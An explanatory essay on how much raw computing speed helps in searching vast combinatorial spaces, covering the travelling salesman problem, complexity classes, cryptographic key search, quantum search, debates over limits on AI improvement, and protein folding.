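# How much does computing speed help in searching vast combinatorial spaces?

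## What is a combinatorial space, and what does speed mean in searching one?

A combinatorial space is the set of all arrangements that a number of separate choices can produce. The possible orders in which a driver could visit a list of towns form one such space, and the possible games of chess form another. Problems in logistics, chip design, mathematics and game playing often require finding one good member of such a space, and the spaces grow so quickly as choices are added that no computer could check every member of a large one. Some critics of forecasts about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a machine that thinks far faster than people would find only a little more than they do. To judge that conclusion, we need to know what the machine is looking for and in what sense it is fast.

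### How choices multiply

The standard example in computer science is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each of a set of cities once and returns to its start, given the distances between them. With five cities, we can fix the starting point because a round trip can start anywhere. That leaves four options for the next stop, then three, then two, then one, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Driving a route backwards doesn't change its length, so we can count each order and its reverse as one route, leaving 12. For n cities, the number of routes is (n − 1)!/2, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from n − 1 down to 1.

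Ten cities allow 181,440 routes, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion (6.1 × 10¹⁶). A computer that checked a billion routes a second would finish the ten-city list in about a fifth of a millisecond, but the twenty-city list would take almost two years. Adding one more city multiplies the number of routes by 20 and increases the time to nearly 39 years. Exhaustive search means checking every candidate until one works or none is left. Finding the shortest route this way requires checking all of them, because the last one might be the shortest.

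In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest tour of 33 American locations. Cook (2017, *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*) counts about 1.3 × 10³⁵ possible routes and estimates that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would need 28 trillion years to check them all if it checked one route per arithmetic operation. His figures actually give about 3 trillion years, but either time is far longer than the age of the universe, about 14 billion years.

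What makes such counts unmanageable is their rate of growth. If a method takes a number of steps proportional to n², n³ or some other fixed power of the problem's size n, its running time grows polynomially. If the number of steps is proportional to 2ⁿ, so that each added item doubles the work, the running time grows exponentially. Cook compares the two on a computer that performs a billion operations a second:

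| Size of problem (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 seconds | 0.000001 seconds |
| 25 | 0.00002 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 50 | 0.0001 seconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 40 trillion years |

### What "hard" means

In the 1960s the mathematician Jack Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm good if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Problems that have a good algorithm make up the class P. The class NP contains every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. For example, if someone claims that a route is shorter than 100 miles, a computer can check the claim by adding up the distances. A verifier is anything that determines whether a candidate is right or how good it is.

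A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial method that handles every instance of any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer either way, and Cook reports that researchers generally doubt a fast method exists.

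AI systems have recently produced claims on related questions. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the result would not by itself settle whether P equals NP, and that no full check by human mathematicians was yet on record. Another claim concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of small conditions. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* relays a chatbot's explanation that an AI system has found a method whose work grows much more slowly than the doubling per item that many researchers had assumed to be unavoidable. The researchers who first proposed that assumption were among those reviewing the claim, and this second-hand account is weak evidence for it.

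NP-hardness describes the worst case. It concerns methods that must find the exact best answer on every instance, and it doesn't determine how long a typical instance takes. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the gap with two ways of sorting a list. Merge sort has the better worst-case guarantee, but quicksort usually finishes first. The gap can be much wider, as in a route problem covering 383 mountain peaks from the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. The number of possible routes has more than 800 digits, but a desktop computer found the shortest one and proved it optimal in 0.88 seconds.

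Newspapers often confuse the time needed to check every route with the time needed to find the best one. The *Washington Post* said a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities, which the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes as a typical error. The figure is reasonable for exhaustive search, which would take about 800 years at a billion routes a second, but it overstates the time needed to solve the problem by a factor of many billions. Real instances tend to have regularities that let good methods use one trial to learn about candidates they haven't tried. Solving the mountain peaks instance quickly still doesn't guarantee a fast result on the next instance, which may be harder.

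### Finding the best, finding enough, and proving it

In 1962, several contestants sent Procter & Gamble the same route, which was the shortest, though none of them could have known that. Two of the winners, the mathematicians Robert Karg and Gerald Thompson, had used a heuristic, which is a rule or learned judgement about which candidates to try first and which to skip, with no guarantee of being right. They had found the best candidate without proving that no better one existed, and the two tasks take very different amounts of work.

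A recent computation shows the size of the difference. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. His heuristic program produced a complete route within an hour, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The next day he merged 47 routes into one about 0.09% shorter, and by 14 December three independent runs had arrived at the same length. Helsgaun's colleagues took until March 2025 to prove that this length was the shortest possible, and the whole computation used about 44 years of processor time.

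The proof establishes a lower bound on the length of any route without listing all the routes, whose number is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. It starts with a relaxed version of the problem in which the salesman may split at a fork and send half of himself down each branch. Every real route is also allowed in this version, so its optimum cannot be longer than the shortest real route. The team then raises the lower bound by adding rules that every real route obeys but many fractional ones break. When adding rules stops helping, the program divides the remaining routes into those that use a certain link and those that do not, and raises the bound for each group. Once the lower bound reaches the length of the route already found, no shorter route can exist.

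A delivery firm would have stopped after the first hour, because for most practical purposes a good enough candidate will do. Sometimes it is also possible to prove how close a candidate is to the optimum. Helsgaun also holds the best known tour of a challenge instance with 1,904,711 cities around the world. Nobody has proved it optimal, but a lower bound given by the University of Waterloo shows that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. Gwern notes that closing the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. A searcher that skips this step avoids much of the difficulty, so an argument that exact optimisation is hard may not apply to an agent that only needs to do well.

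### Three ways to be faster

The simplest kind of speed is serial speed, which means completing steps that depend on one another sooner, as when a processor performs twice as many operations a second. Parallel speed means doing more independent steps at once. The Korean computation used parallel speed to fit 44 years of processor time into about three months, equivalent to about 175 processor cores running continuously. Dividing the routes into subsets suits this approach because different cores can work on different subsets. Extra cores help less with adding rules to the relaxed problem, because each round starts from the previous round's solution.

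A searcher can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. A 1962 method for the travelling salesman problem takes time proportional to n² × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of cities. For 20 cities, that expression equals about 420 million, while the number of routes is 61 quadrillion. For the 33 cities of the Procter & Gamble contest, it equals about 9 trillion, and a computer performing a billion operations a second would finish that many in under three hours. Real programs would need some multiple of these figures, but even a thousand times as many operations would take under four months, compared with trillions of years for the supercomputer.

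The University of Waterloo team that solved the Korean tour made a smaller saving of the same kind. In 2021 it had solved a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, which took 386,025 subproblems and 97 processor-years. The Korean tour had about 24,000 more stops but took 2,121 subproblems and 44 processor-years. The program spent longer on each decision, testing 16 ways of dividing the routes before choosing one. The team cautions that it may have been lucky with this tour, since it can't run enough trials to find out.

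Only serial and parallel speed are raw speed. Someone waiting for an answer can't tell the three kinds apart, but their effects differ as problems grow. A faster machine multiplies the steps per second by a fixed number, while a better method can change how quickly the number of steps grows with problem size.

### The combinatorial explosion in early AI

Computer scientists met this difficulty as soon as they tried to program games. If a game offers b options at each move, a number called the branching factor, then d moves in a row give bᵈ possible sequences. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took about 30 legal moves as typical for chess. One move by each side then gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need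 "over 10⁹⁰ years" to choose its first move, but his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position. It would be far shorter than a list of all games, because many games pass through the same positions, but at roughly 10⁴³ entries it was no more practical.

Shannon aimed for skilful play rather than perfect play. His program would look a few moves ahead, assume that the opponent always picks the most damaging reply, and score the resulting positions with an approximate formula that counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. Nobody has a verifier for these positions, so the formula takes its place. Shannon distinguished programs that examine every line to a fixed depth from programs that follow only the promising ones. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, the selective kind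 was more popular until the 1970s, when more processing power and more efficient algorithms made the near-exhaustive kind stronger.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill was more pessimistic. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and his survey opens the collection by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), the *Lighthill Report*. He thought one general cause of the field's disappointments was its failure to account for the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine the items in a program's knowledge base. In automated theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also argued that a computer could calculate several orders of magnitude faster than a person and still have no decisive advantage at chess, because the number of possible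 positions was incomparably greater than that difference in speed. The best chess programs of the day played like experienced club amateurs, and he credited what success they had to heuristics, by which he meant human knowledge that programmers had stored in the machine.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing it. He added that chess programs erred mostly by failing to examine a line of play, and less often by misjudging the position at the end of one.

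In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the earliest AI programs, made the combinatorial explosion central to their account of intelligence. They argued that a system solves problems by searching, and that its intelligence lies in using what it knows about a problem to keep the search small, not in how much it searches. They observed that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred lines of play, while programs of the time might generate a million. They also noted that if solutions are scattered at random, no searcher can be more intelligent than another. In such a space, a searcher can gain an advantage only by trying more candidates. They warned against relying on even the biggest and fastest machines to make up for unselective search, and thought brute-force chess was unpromising, though they knew of no theory that ruled it out.

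Machines later beat every human player at chess. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* dates the turning point to when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player. Lighthill had inferred from the number of chess positions that speed would help little, so his inference failed in his own example. However, the result doesn't show how much of the success came from speed and how much from better methods.

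To separate the two, suppose that two searchers apply the same method to the same problem, but one takes k times as many steps in the same time, where k is its speed-up factor. The faster searcher could solve a larger problem exactly, find a better candidate by a given deadline, reach the same answer sooner, or win more often against the slower searcher. The same k may help little with the first of these and a great deal with another. How much does the faster searcher gain on each measure, and what does that gain depend on?

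## Why might a vast space cancel an advantage in speed?

Speed helps least when a searcher must solve a problem exactly and has no better method than exhaustive search. A machine that checks a billion routes a second would need nearly 39 years for the 21-city search. A machine a million times faster would need about 20 minutes, but it would still need about 140 million years for 30 cities, because the nine extra cities multiply the number of routes by far more than a million.

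### What a k-fold speed-up adds

Suppose a method takes bⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a searcher has time for W steps. The largest problem it can finish is the one for which bⁿ = W. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = log W / log b.

A searcher that is k times as fast has time for kW steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the largest problem it can finish is

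n′ = log(kW) / log b = n + log k / log b.

If a searcher must check all b^n candidates in a space of size n, making it k times faster increases the size it can handle in the same time by log k / log b, whatever the value of n. If each unit of size is a yes-or-no choice, b equals 2, and each doubling of speed lets the searcher handle exactly one more choice, whether it could previously handle 30 or 300.

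With polynomial growth, speed multiplies the size of the largest solvable problem. If the work is nᶜ for some fixed power c, a searcher k times faster can handle a problem k^(1/c) times as large in the same time. Chalmers' textbook page *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* explains that when the work is proportional to n, a machine ten times faster can sort 100,000 records in the time the old one took for 10,000. If the work is 2ⁿ, a tenfold speed-up adds only about 3 to the largest solvable n.

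Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, set out this comparison in a table of the largest problems that a computer could solve in an hour before and after a speed-up of 100 or 1,000 times. Poole, in *Understanding Time Complexity*, reproduces it. The thousand-fold speed-up adds 9.97 to n at 2ⁿ and 6.29 at 3ⁿ, but multiplies n by 10 at n³. The same calculation extends to a million-fold speed-up:

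| Work grows as | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | n × 2.15 | n × 10 | n × 100 |
| 1.3ⁿ | n + 8.8 | n + 26.3 | n + 52.7 |
| 2ⁿ | n + 3.3 | n + 10.0 | n + 19.9 |
| n! (exhaustive route search, starting from 20 cities) | no extra city | 2 extra cities | 4 extra cities |

The last row depends on the starting size because factorial growth has no fixed b. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the number of routes by 20, and the next city multiplies it by 21. A million-fold speed-up allows four extra cities, which multiply the work by 212,520, but not a fifth, which would raise that factor to about 5 million. Starting from 100 cities, the same speed-up allows only two more.

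Extra speed also helps more with a better method. Starting from the 33 cities of the Procter & Gamble contest, a million-fold speed-up lets an exhaustive search handle 3 more cities in the same time. The 1962 method can handle 18 more, because its work grows as n² × 2ⁿ, so each extra city only slightly more than doubles the work.

### Guessing a cryptographic key

Cryptographers rely on this arithmetic. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows part of the original message can test a key by using it to unscramble the text and checking whether that part appears. The test is quick and reliable. But designers build ciphers so that a key with one wrong bit produces output as meaningless as a key with many wrong bits, so a failed test rules out that key and gives no hint about where to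 look next.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has about 72 quadrillion possible 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. Testing every key would have taken it about nine days. A machine a million times faster would also need about nine days to test every 76-bit key.

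The newer Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) uses keys of at least 128 bits. Searching all 128-bit keys in nine days would require a machine 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) times as fast as the one from 1998. If processing power doubled every two years, reaching that speed would take 144 years. AES scrambles each block of text in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key adds about 40% to the defender's work while multiplying the attacker's by 2¹²⁸.

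The protection weakens if an attacker can use structure in the cipher. *Orders of Magnitude*, a web page about running times, cites Mitsuru Matsui's 1994 attack on DES, which deduced a key from 2⁴³ pairs of original and scrambled texts without trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. The page also lists the factoring of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that protected a message in another kind of cipher. The factoring took about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions, which is 5,000 years of work for a processor executing a million instructions a second. Trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root would have taken around 10⁶⁴ divisions.

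### Physical limits and quantum search

No machine that anyone could build can search every possible key if the keys are long enough. The estimates in *Orders of Magnitude* imply that all the world's computers had executed about 2⁸⁰ instructions by 2008. It also describes a hypothetical computer made of all the atoms in the sun, with one processor for every million atoms. On its assumptions, this computer would execute about 2²⁶⁸ instructions in a million years. That is about 4,000 instructions for each possible 256-bit key, but enough to search only a tiny fraction of the 512-bit keys.

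Even this overstates what an ordinary computer could do, because it leaves out energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If testing a key erased only one bit, testing all 2²⁵⁶ keys would release about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. Converting the sun's entire mass into energy would yield about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules.

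Under Landauer's limit, searching all 128-bit keys would take at least about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly a year of Britain's electricity use, so the limit doesn't rule out that search. However, real chips use far more energy than the minimum, and testing a key takes many operations. A computer that never erased information could avoid the limit in principle, but ordinary computers erase information constantly.

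A quantum computer can search an unstructured space in fewer steps than an ordinary computer, which needs about N/2 trials on average to find the right answer among N candidates. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm starts by putting the machine into a combination of all N candidates. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability that a measurement will return that candidate. At first every amplitude is 1/√N. Each round raises the right candidate's amplitude by up to about 2/√N, so after about 0.8 × √N rounds it is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the right answer.

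With a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. A quantum computer that completed a billion rounds a second would take about 460 years. Doubling the key length to 256 bits raises the number of rounds to about 2¹²⁸, which is roughly the number of guesses needed to try every 128-bit key without Grover's algorithm.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that any quantum algorithm searching an unstructured space of N candidates needs a number of steps at least proportional to √N. They compared the machine's state when a particular candidate is right with its state when none is. Each step can push these two states apart only by an amount proportional to the amplitude on that candidate. The squares of all the amplitudes add up to 1, so the machine can't place a large amplitude on every candidate. For at least some candidates the amplitude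 stays around 1/√N, so the machine needs about √N steps to distinguish the two states.

The square root of 2ⁿ is 2^(n/2), so quantum search lowers b from 2 to about 1.41. Making a quantum computer a million times faster therefore adds 40 bits to the longest key it can search, compared with 20 for an ordinary computer. Adding more quantum computers helps less than making one faster. If a million of them each search a millionth of the space, they finish only a thousand times sooner, because each one's work depends on the square root of its share, and so they add only 20 bits. In ordinary exhaustive search, a million computers are as good as one that is a million times faster.

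Some computer scientists go further and propose a limit on all possible hardware. Their proposal, the extended Church–Turing thesis, compares hardware with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Princeton University's *Intractability* states the thesis as follows: if any physical device solves a problem in time T, a Turing machine can solve it in some fixed power of T. If the thesis is true and a Turing machine needs exponential time for a problem, new hardware might lower b but could not make the growth polynomial.

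Grover's algorithm fits within this limit, but Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring numbers may break it. Shor's algorithm runs in polynomial time. No known factoring algorithm for ordinary computers does, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

### When hard problems grow exponentially

Key search grows as 2ⁿ because designers built ciphers that way. For the hard problems that arise in logistics or mathematics, exponential growth is an assumption, and even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish it. The best method for some NP-hard problem might take 2^√n steps, which eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A million-fold speed-up would then add about 20 to √n instead of to n, so a searcher that could handle n = 100 could now handle about 900.

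Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which would rule out such methods. It states that for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the worst instances with n yes-or-no values to choose. If the hypothesis is true, better methods can lower b for 3-SAT, but not all the way to 1.

The best 3-SAT methods with proven guarantees take roughly 1.3ⁿ steps to solve a problem with n yes-or-no values, so a million-fold speed-up lets them handle about 53 more values in the worst case. The 3-SAT method that Twyman's article attributes to an AI system would apparently refute the hypothesis, if checking confirms it.

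### From the arithmetic to a limit on AI

Several writers have used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI will gain little from better hardware or greater intelligence. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction author Ramez Naam uses it to dispute the idea that an AI could rapidly design a series of ever smarter successors. He argues that most real-world problems become harder much faster than they become larger. His example is computational chemistry, where exact calculations are still impractical for systems with more than a few electrons, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

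Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, called Naam's essay excellent but disagreed with its conclusion. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because both depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Robert J. Marks makes a more direct argument in Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*. He imagines a computer that takes a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. If its speed doubles, it can search 100,001 bits in the same time. After 40 doublings it is more than a trillion times faster but can search only 100,040 bits, and a trillion computers working in parallel do no better. Marks extends this conclusion to training deep-learning systems. That extension is weak, because training repeatedly adjusts a system's settings in the direction that reduces errors instead of trying every possible combination.

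Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, draws a milder conclusion in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*. He argues that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can work on them will still have jobs. Gwern considers this a similar argument and replies that chess and Go, which Myhrvold cites as AI's most impressive successes, are computationally hard in just the way he describes. This reply weakens any argument that computational hardness keeps people safe from machines, though Myhrvold was writing about jobs and did not claim a general limit on AI's power.

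*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a recent work by philosophers of mathematics, makes a related case for doubts about AI in mathematics, based on two established results. One is that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (a standard formal language for mathematics), whether it is provable. The other is that satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard.

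In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this position the "intelligence fizzle" and summarises it as "Most search spaces are exponentially vast, and low-hanging fruits are exhausted quickly." On this view, an AI that put an amount of work w into improving itself would gain only log(w), and millions of copies of a genius such as John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky presents this as one of three possibilities and defends the opposite one, in which AI improves itself very quickly.

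Gwern reconstructs the full argument as a series of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

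If all five are true, an AI that became the best agent in the world would change little. The conclusion in Gwern's version is broader, that all AIs together would change little. This also requires assuming that their small effects don't add up to a large one.

### How much larger is "slightly larger"?

The log k / log b result supports the step from "only small problems are solvable" to "the best agent solves only slightly larger ones", but how slight the difference is depends on where the searcher starts. Dividing the faster searcher's limit by the slower one's gives

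n′ / n = 1 + log k / log W.

For any method whose work grows as bⁿ, the proportional gain depends only on the speed-up and on the number of steps the slower searcher could already take, not on the base b.

The gain in Marks's example looks tiny because he starts from 100,000 bits. No computer could search that space exhaustively in a year, since the number of candidates has more than 30,000 digits. A table from the University of Maryland gives more realistic limits for a computer that performs a billion operations a second. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ operations, the computer can solve one of size 30 in a second and one of size 55 in a year. A million-fold speed-up would raise the one-year limit to 75, an increase of more than a third.

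The proportional gain is larger still for a slow searcher. Someone who checked one candidate a second for a 40-year career of eight-hour working days would check about 288 million, enough to try every combination of 28 yes-or-no choices. A machine using the same method a million times faster could handle 48 choices in the same time. That is more than a slight increase, although neither could finish searching a problem with 100 such choices.

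Naam's chemistry example supports his argument less than it appears to, because it combines two kinds of growth. The fastest approximate methods he describes take work proportional to N², where N is the size of the system, so a trillion-fold increase in computing power allows a system a million times larger. Naam notes that these methods are also the least accurate, so a chemist might still get the wrong answer. The work grows exponentially only for the exact calculation, where the same increase in computing power extends the system by the equivalent of about 40 yes-or-no choices.

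### What the arithmetic leaves open

The result compares two searchers that use the same method, but an AI and a person may use different ones. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to every ordinary computer and plausibly to human brains as well, so it doesn't tell us how well computers will perform compared with people. Aaronson argues that machines could outdo people by having better imperfect heuristics, without a fast method for every NP problem.

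Mathematicians also don't yet know how good a method could be. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that a fast algorithm for a search problem might not search at all, but instead calculate some numerical property of the input and read the answer from that. To prove that the classes P and NP differ, a mathematician would have to rule out every such algorithm, however strange.

The claim that most important tasks are hard is also difficult to establish. Fortune (2023) reported that finding the shortest route through a few hundred points would take years on a supercomputer, but the Korean mountain peaks instance shows that it doesn't always. Garey and Johnson wrote that discovering that a problem is NP-complete is "usually just the beginning of work on that ...", and advised designers to look for special cases, methods that are usually fast, or solutions that meet most of the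 requirements.

Changing the task can also remove the hard problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a human worker. Its owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location.

The formula gives the size of the largest solvable problem but not the value of solving it, so it can't be used to assess the premises about rewards and consequences.

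Some critics of Gwern's essay agree with its conclusion that AI could be dangerous. One was an anonymous commenter, lazygraduatestudent, who reported studying complexity theory and joined a 2016 online discussion of the essay. The commenter accepted that worst-case results and constant factors can mislead, but objected that many problems are hard in practice for reasons the theory explains. One example was working out who would win a game of Go from a random position, and by how much, if both sides played perfectly. The commenter thought that even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might not solve this before the end of the universe. An AI could still beat every human player, because it only has to play better than they do.

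The commenter also gave the example of chaotic systems such as the weather. Small errors in the starting measurements of these systems grow exponentially, so each doubling of precision extends a reliable forecast by only a fixed amount of time. The same logarithmic relationship limits exhaustive search. Gwern replied that weather forecasts had improved greatly anyway, and that an AI might be able to control a system it couldn't predict.

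The two disagreed most sharply about cryptography. lazygraduatestudent argued that people could use ciphers to keep messages secret even from a superintelligent AI. Gwern conceded that an AI couldn't find an AES key by brute force, but expected it to bypass the cipher by breaking into one of the computers or recording the sounds of a keyboard. lazygraduatestudent answered that this would require access to one of the devices, which people could try to prevent.

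Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic. Extra speed won't let an attacker break a sound cipher by guessing keys. But the wider argument about AI holds only if most important tasks resemble key guessing, with no other way to reach the goal, and neither the theory nor the key-search record shows that they do. Another participant in the lazygraduatestudent thread doubted that most naturally occurring problems are nearly as hard as cryptography, because cryptographers design their problems to be unsolvable.

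## Does the size of a space show how hard it is to search?

Most search problems, unlike key guessing, give some sign of progress along the way, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to how much work the search takes.

### One hundred switches

Suppose a panel has 100 two-position switches and a lamp that lights only when every switch is in its correct position. The panel has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each failed trial rules out only the setting tried. A full search at a billion trials a second would take about 40 trillion years. A machine a million times faster would still need 40 million years. In 40 trillion years, it could search a panel with only 20 more switches.

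Now replace the lamp with a counter that shows how many switches are correct. The searcher flips one switch at random and flips it back if the count falls. A random starting position has about 50 wrong switches. When w switches are wrong, a random flip corrects one of them with probability w/100, so the next improvement takes 100/w trials on average. Adding up these waits from w = 50 down to w = 1 gives

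100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450 trials.

A person making one trial a second would finish in seven and a half minutes. A machine a million times faster would finish in less than half a millisecond, or could set about 26 million switches in seven and a half minutes. The number of possible settings for a panel that large has almost 8 million digits.

Many problems fall between these two. Suppose the panel has ten blocks of ten switches, and the counter shows how many blocks are completely correct. The searcher can try the 1,024 settings of one block while leaving the others alone, keep the setting that raises the count, and move on to the next block. That takes at most 10,240 trials. With two blocks of 50 switches, the same method takes up to 2.3 × 10¹⁵ trials, or 26 days at a billion a second. The work grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but exponentially with the size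 of a block, because the searcher must get a whole block right at once. For a fixed number of blocks, a million-fold speed-up lets the searcher handle about 20 more switches per block in the same time.

### Reusing partial solutions

Computers can also search some vast spaces exactly. Suppose a driver wants the quickest route to a junction 20 blocks east and 20 blocks north, some streets are slower than others, and the driver only ever heads east or north. There are about 138 billion such routes. The driver can reach any junction only from its neighbour to the west or its neighbour to the south, and the quickest route to it must begin with the quickest route to one of those two neighbours. Otherwise the driver could swap in a quicker beginning.

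A computer that works outwards from the start therefore needs to store only one travel time for each junction, which it finds by comparing two options. The whole search uses each of the 840 stretches of street once. A grid of 100 by 100 blocks has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ routes but only 20,200 stretches. A machine a million times faster could handle a city a thousand times as long and a thousand times as wide in the same time. In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published a method that does the same for any road network.

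The travelling salesman problem allows less reuse. Two partial routes that end in the same city can be compared only if they have visited the same set of cities, because otherwise they have different cities left to visit. The 1962 method from the first section keeps the shortest partial route for every combination of visited cities and current city. There are about 2ⁿ sets of cities, so the method's running time includes a factor of 2ⁿ.

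Matching problems, such as giving each of n workers one of n jobs at the lowest total cost, also have a fast exact method. There are n! possible assignments, but the standard methods take about n³ steps. If an assignment isn't the cheapest, some group of workers can lower the total by passing their jobs around in a ring, and a computer can find such a ring with the techniques used to find shortest paths.

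Matching can even have a larger space than a hard problem. Suppose a planner gives each of 20 cities a different next stop and allows the result to split into several separate loops. This is a matching problem with about 900 quadrillion candidates. Requiring a single loop turns it into the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard but has only about 120 quadrillion candidates, counting both directions of travel.

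### How proteins find their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of 100 links can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, and trying ten trillion of them a second would take around 10²⁷ years. Yet proteins often fold in seconds or less. Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random, and other scientists later called the mismatch Levinthal's paradox.

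Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi showed in 1992 how little guidance a protein needs. In their model, each link moves independently between one correct position and several incorrect ones, and an incorrect position costs a little extra energy, U. With two incorrect positions, the ratio of the time a link spends in them to the time it spends in the correct one is

K = 2e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Each link is correct for a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so all N links are correct together for a fraction 1/(1 + K)ᴺ. If a correct link goes wrong at rate r, the average time to reach the fully correct shape is roughly

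(1 + K)ᴺ / (N × r).

With no energy difference, K is 2 and the chain has to search all 3¹⁰⁰ shapes. An energy difference of 2kT lowers K to about 0.27. If an incorrect link corrects itself at a rate of about a billion times a second, this energy difference cuts the folding time from around 10²⁹ years to about one second.

The bias reduces the base b from 3 to 1.27, but the growth is still exponential. A million-fold speed-up would extend the longest chain that could fold in a given time by about 13 links without the bias and about 58 with it. The model assumes that the correct position of each link has lower energy regardless of the other links' positions, which is only roughly true of real proteins. Evolution has also favoured chains that fold reliably, while most random chains of amino acids do not. Computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified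 models that allow any sequence. The calculation therefore explains why natural proteins fold, but it doesn't show that every chain would.

A program can predict a protein's shape without simulating how the chain folds, as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted the backbones of proteins with a median error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. For a new protein, the program first looks up related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. A neural network repeatedly revises its estimates for every pair of positions and then calculates coordinates for the whole chain. A chain of 100 amino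 acids has only 10,000 ordered pairs.

Gwern quotes Naam, who lists some cases of protein folding among exponentially difficult problems, and replies by pointing to AlphaFold 2. The reply works for natural proteins that resemble known ones. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when it finds few related sequences, and it doesn't show how a protein reaches its shape. Its advantage came from experimental data and from evolutionary data on which mutations occur together, neither of which a faster simulation would have had.

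In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges criticises creationists who make the same mistake that lies behind the paradox. They count the possible proteins, note that very few work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than drawing new ones at random from the whole space. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96% alike, so a few changes to one can produce the other. Gyges concludes that the size of a landscape doesn't matter as long as it is smooth enough to climb.

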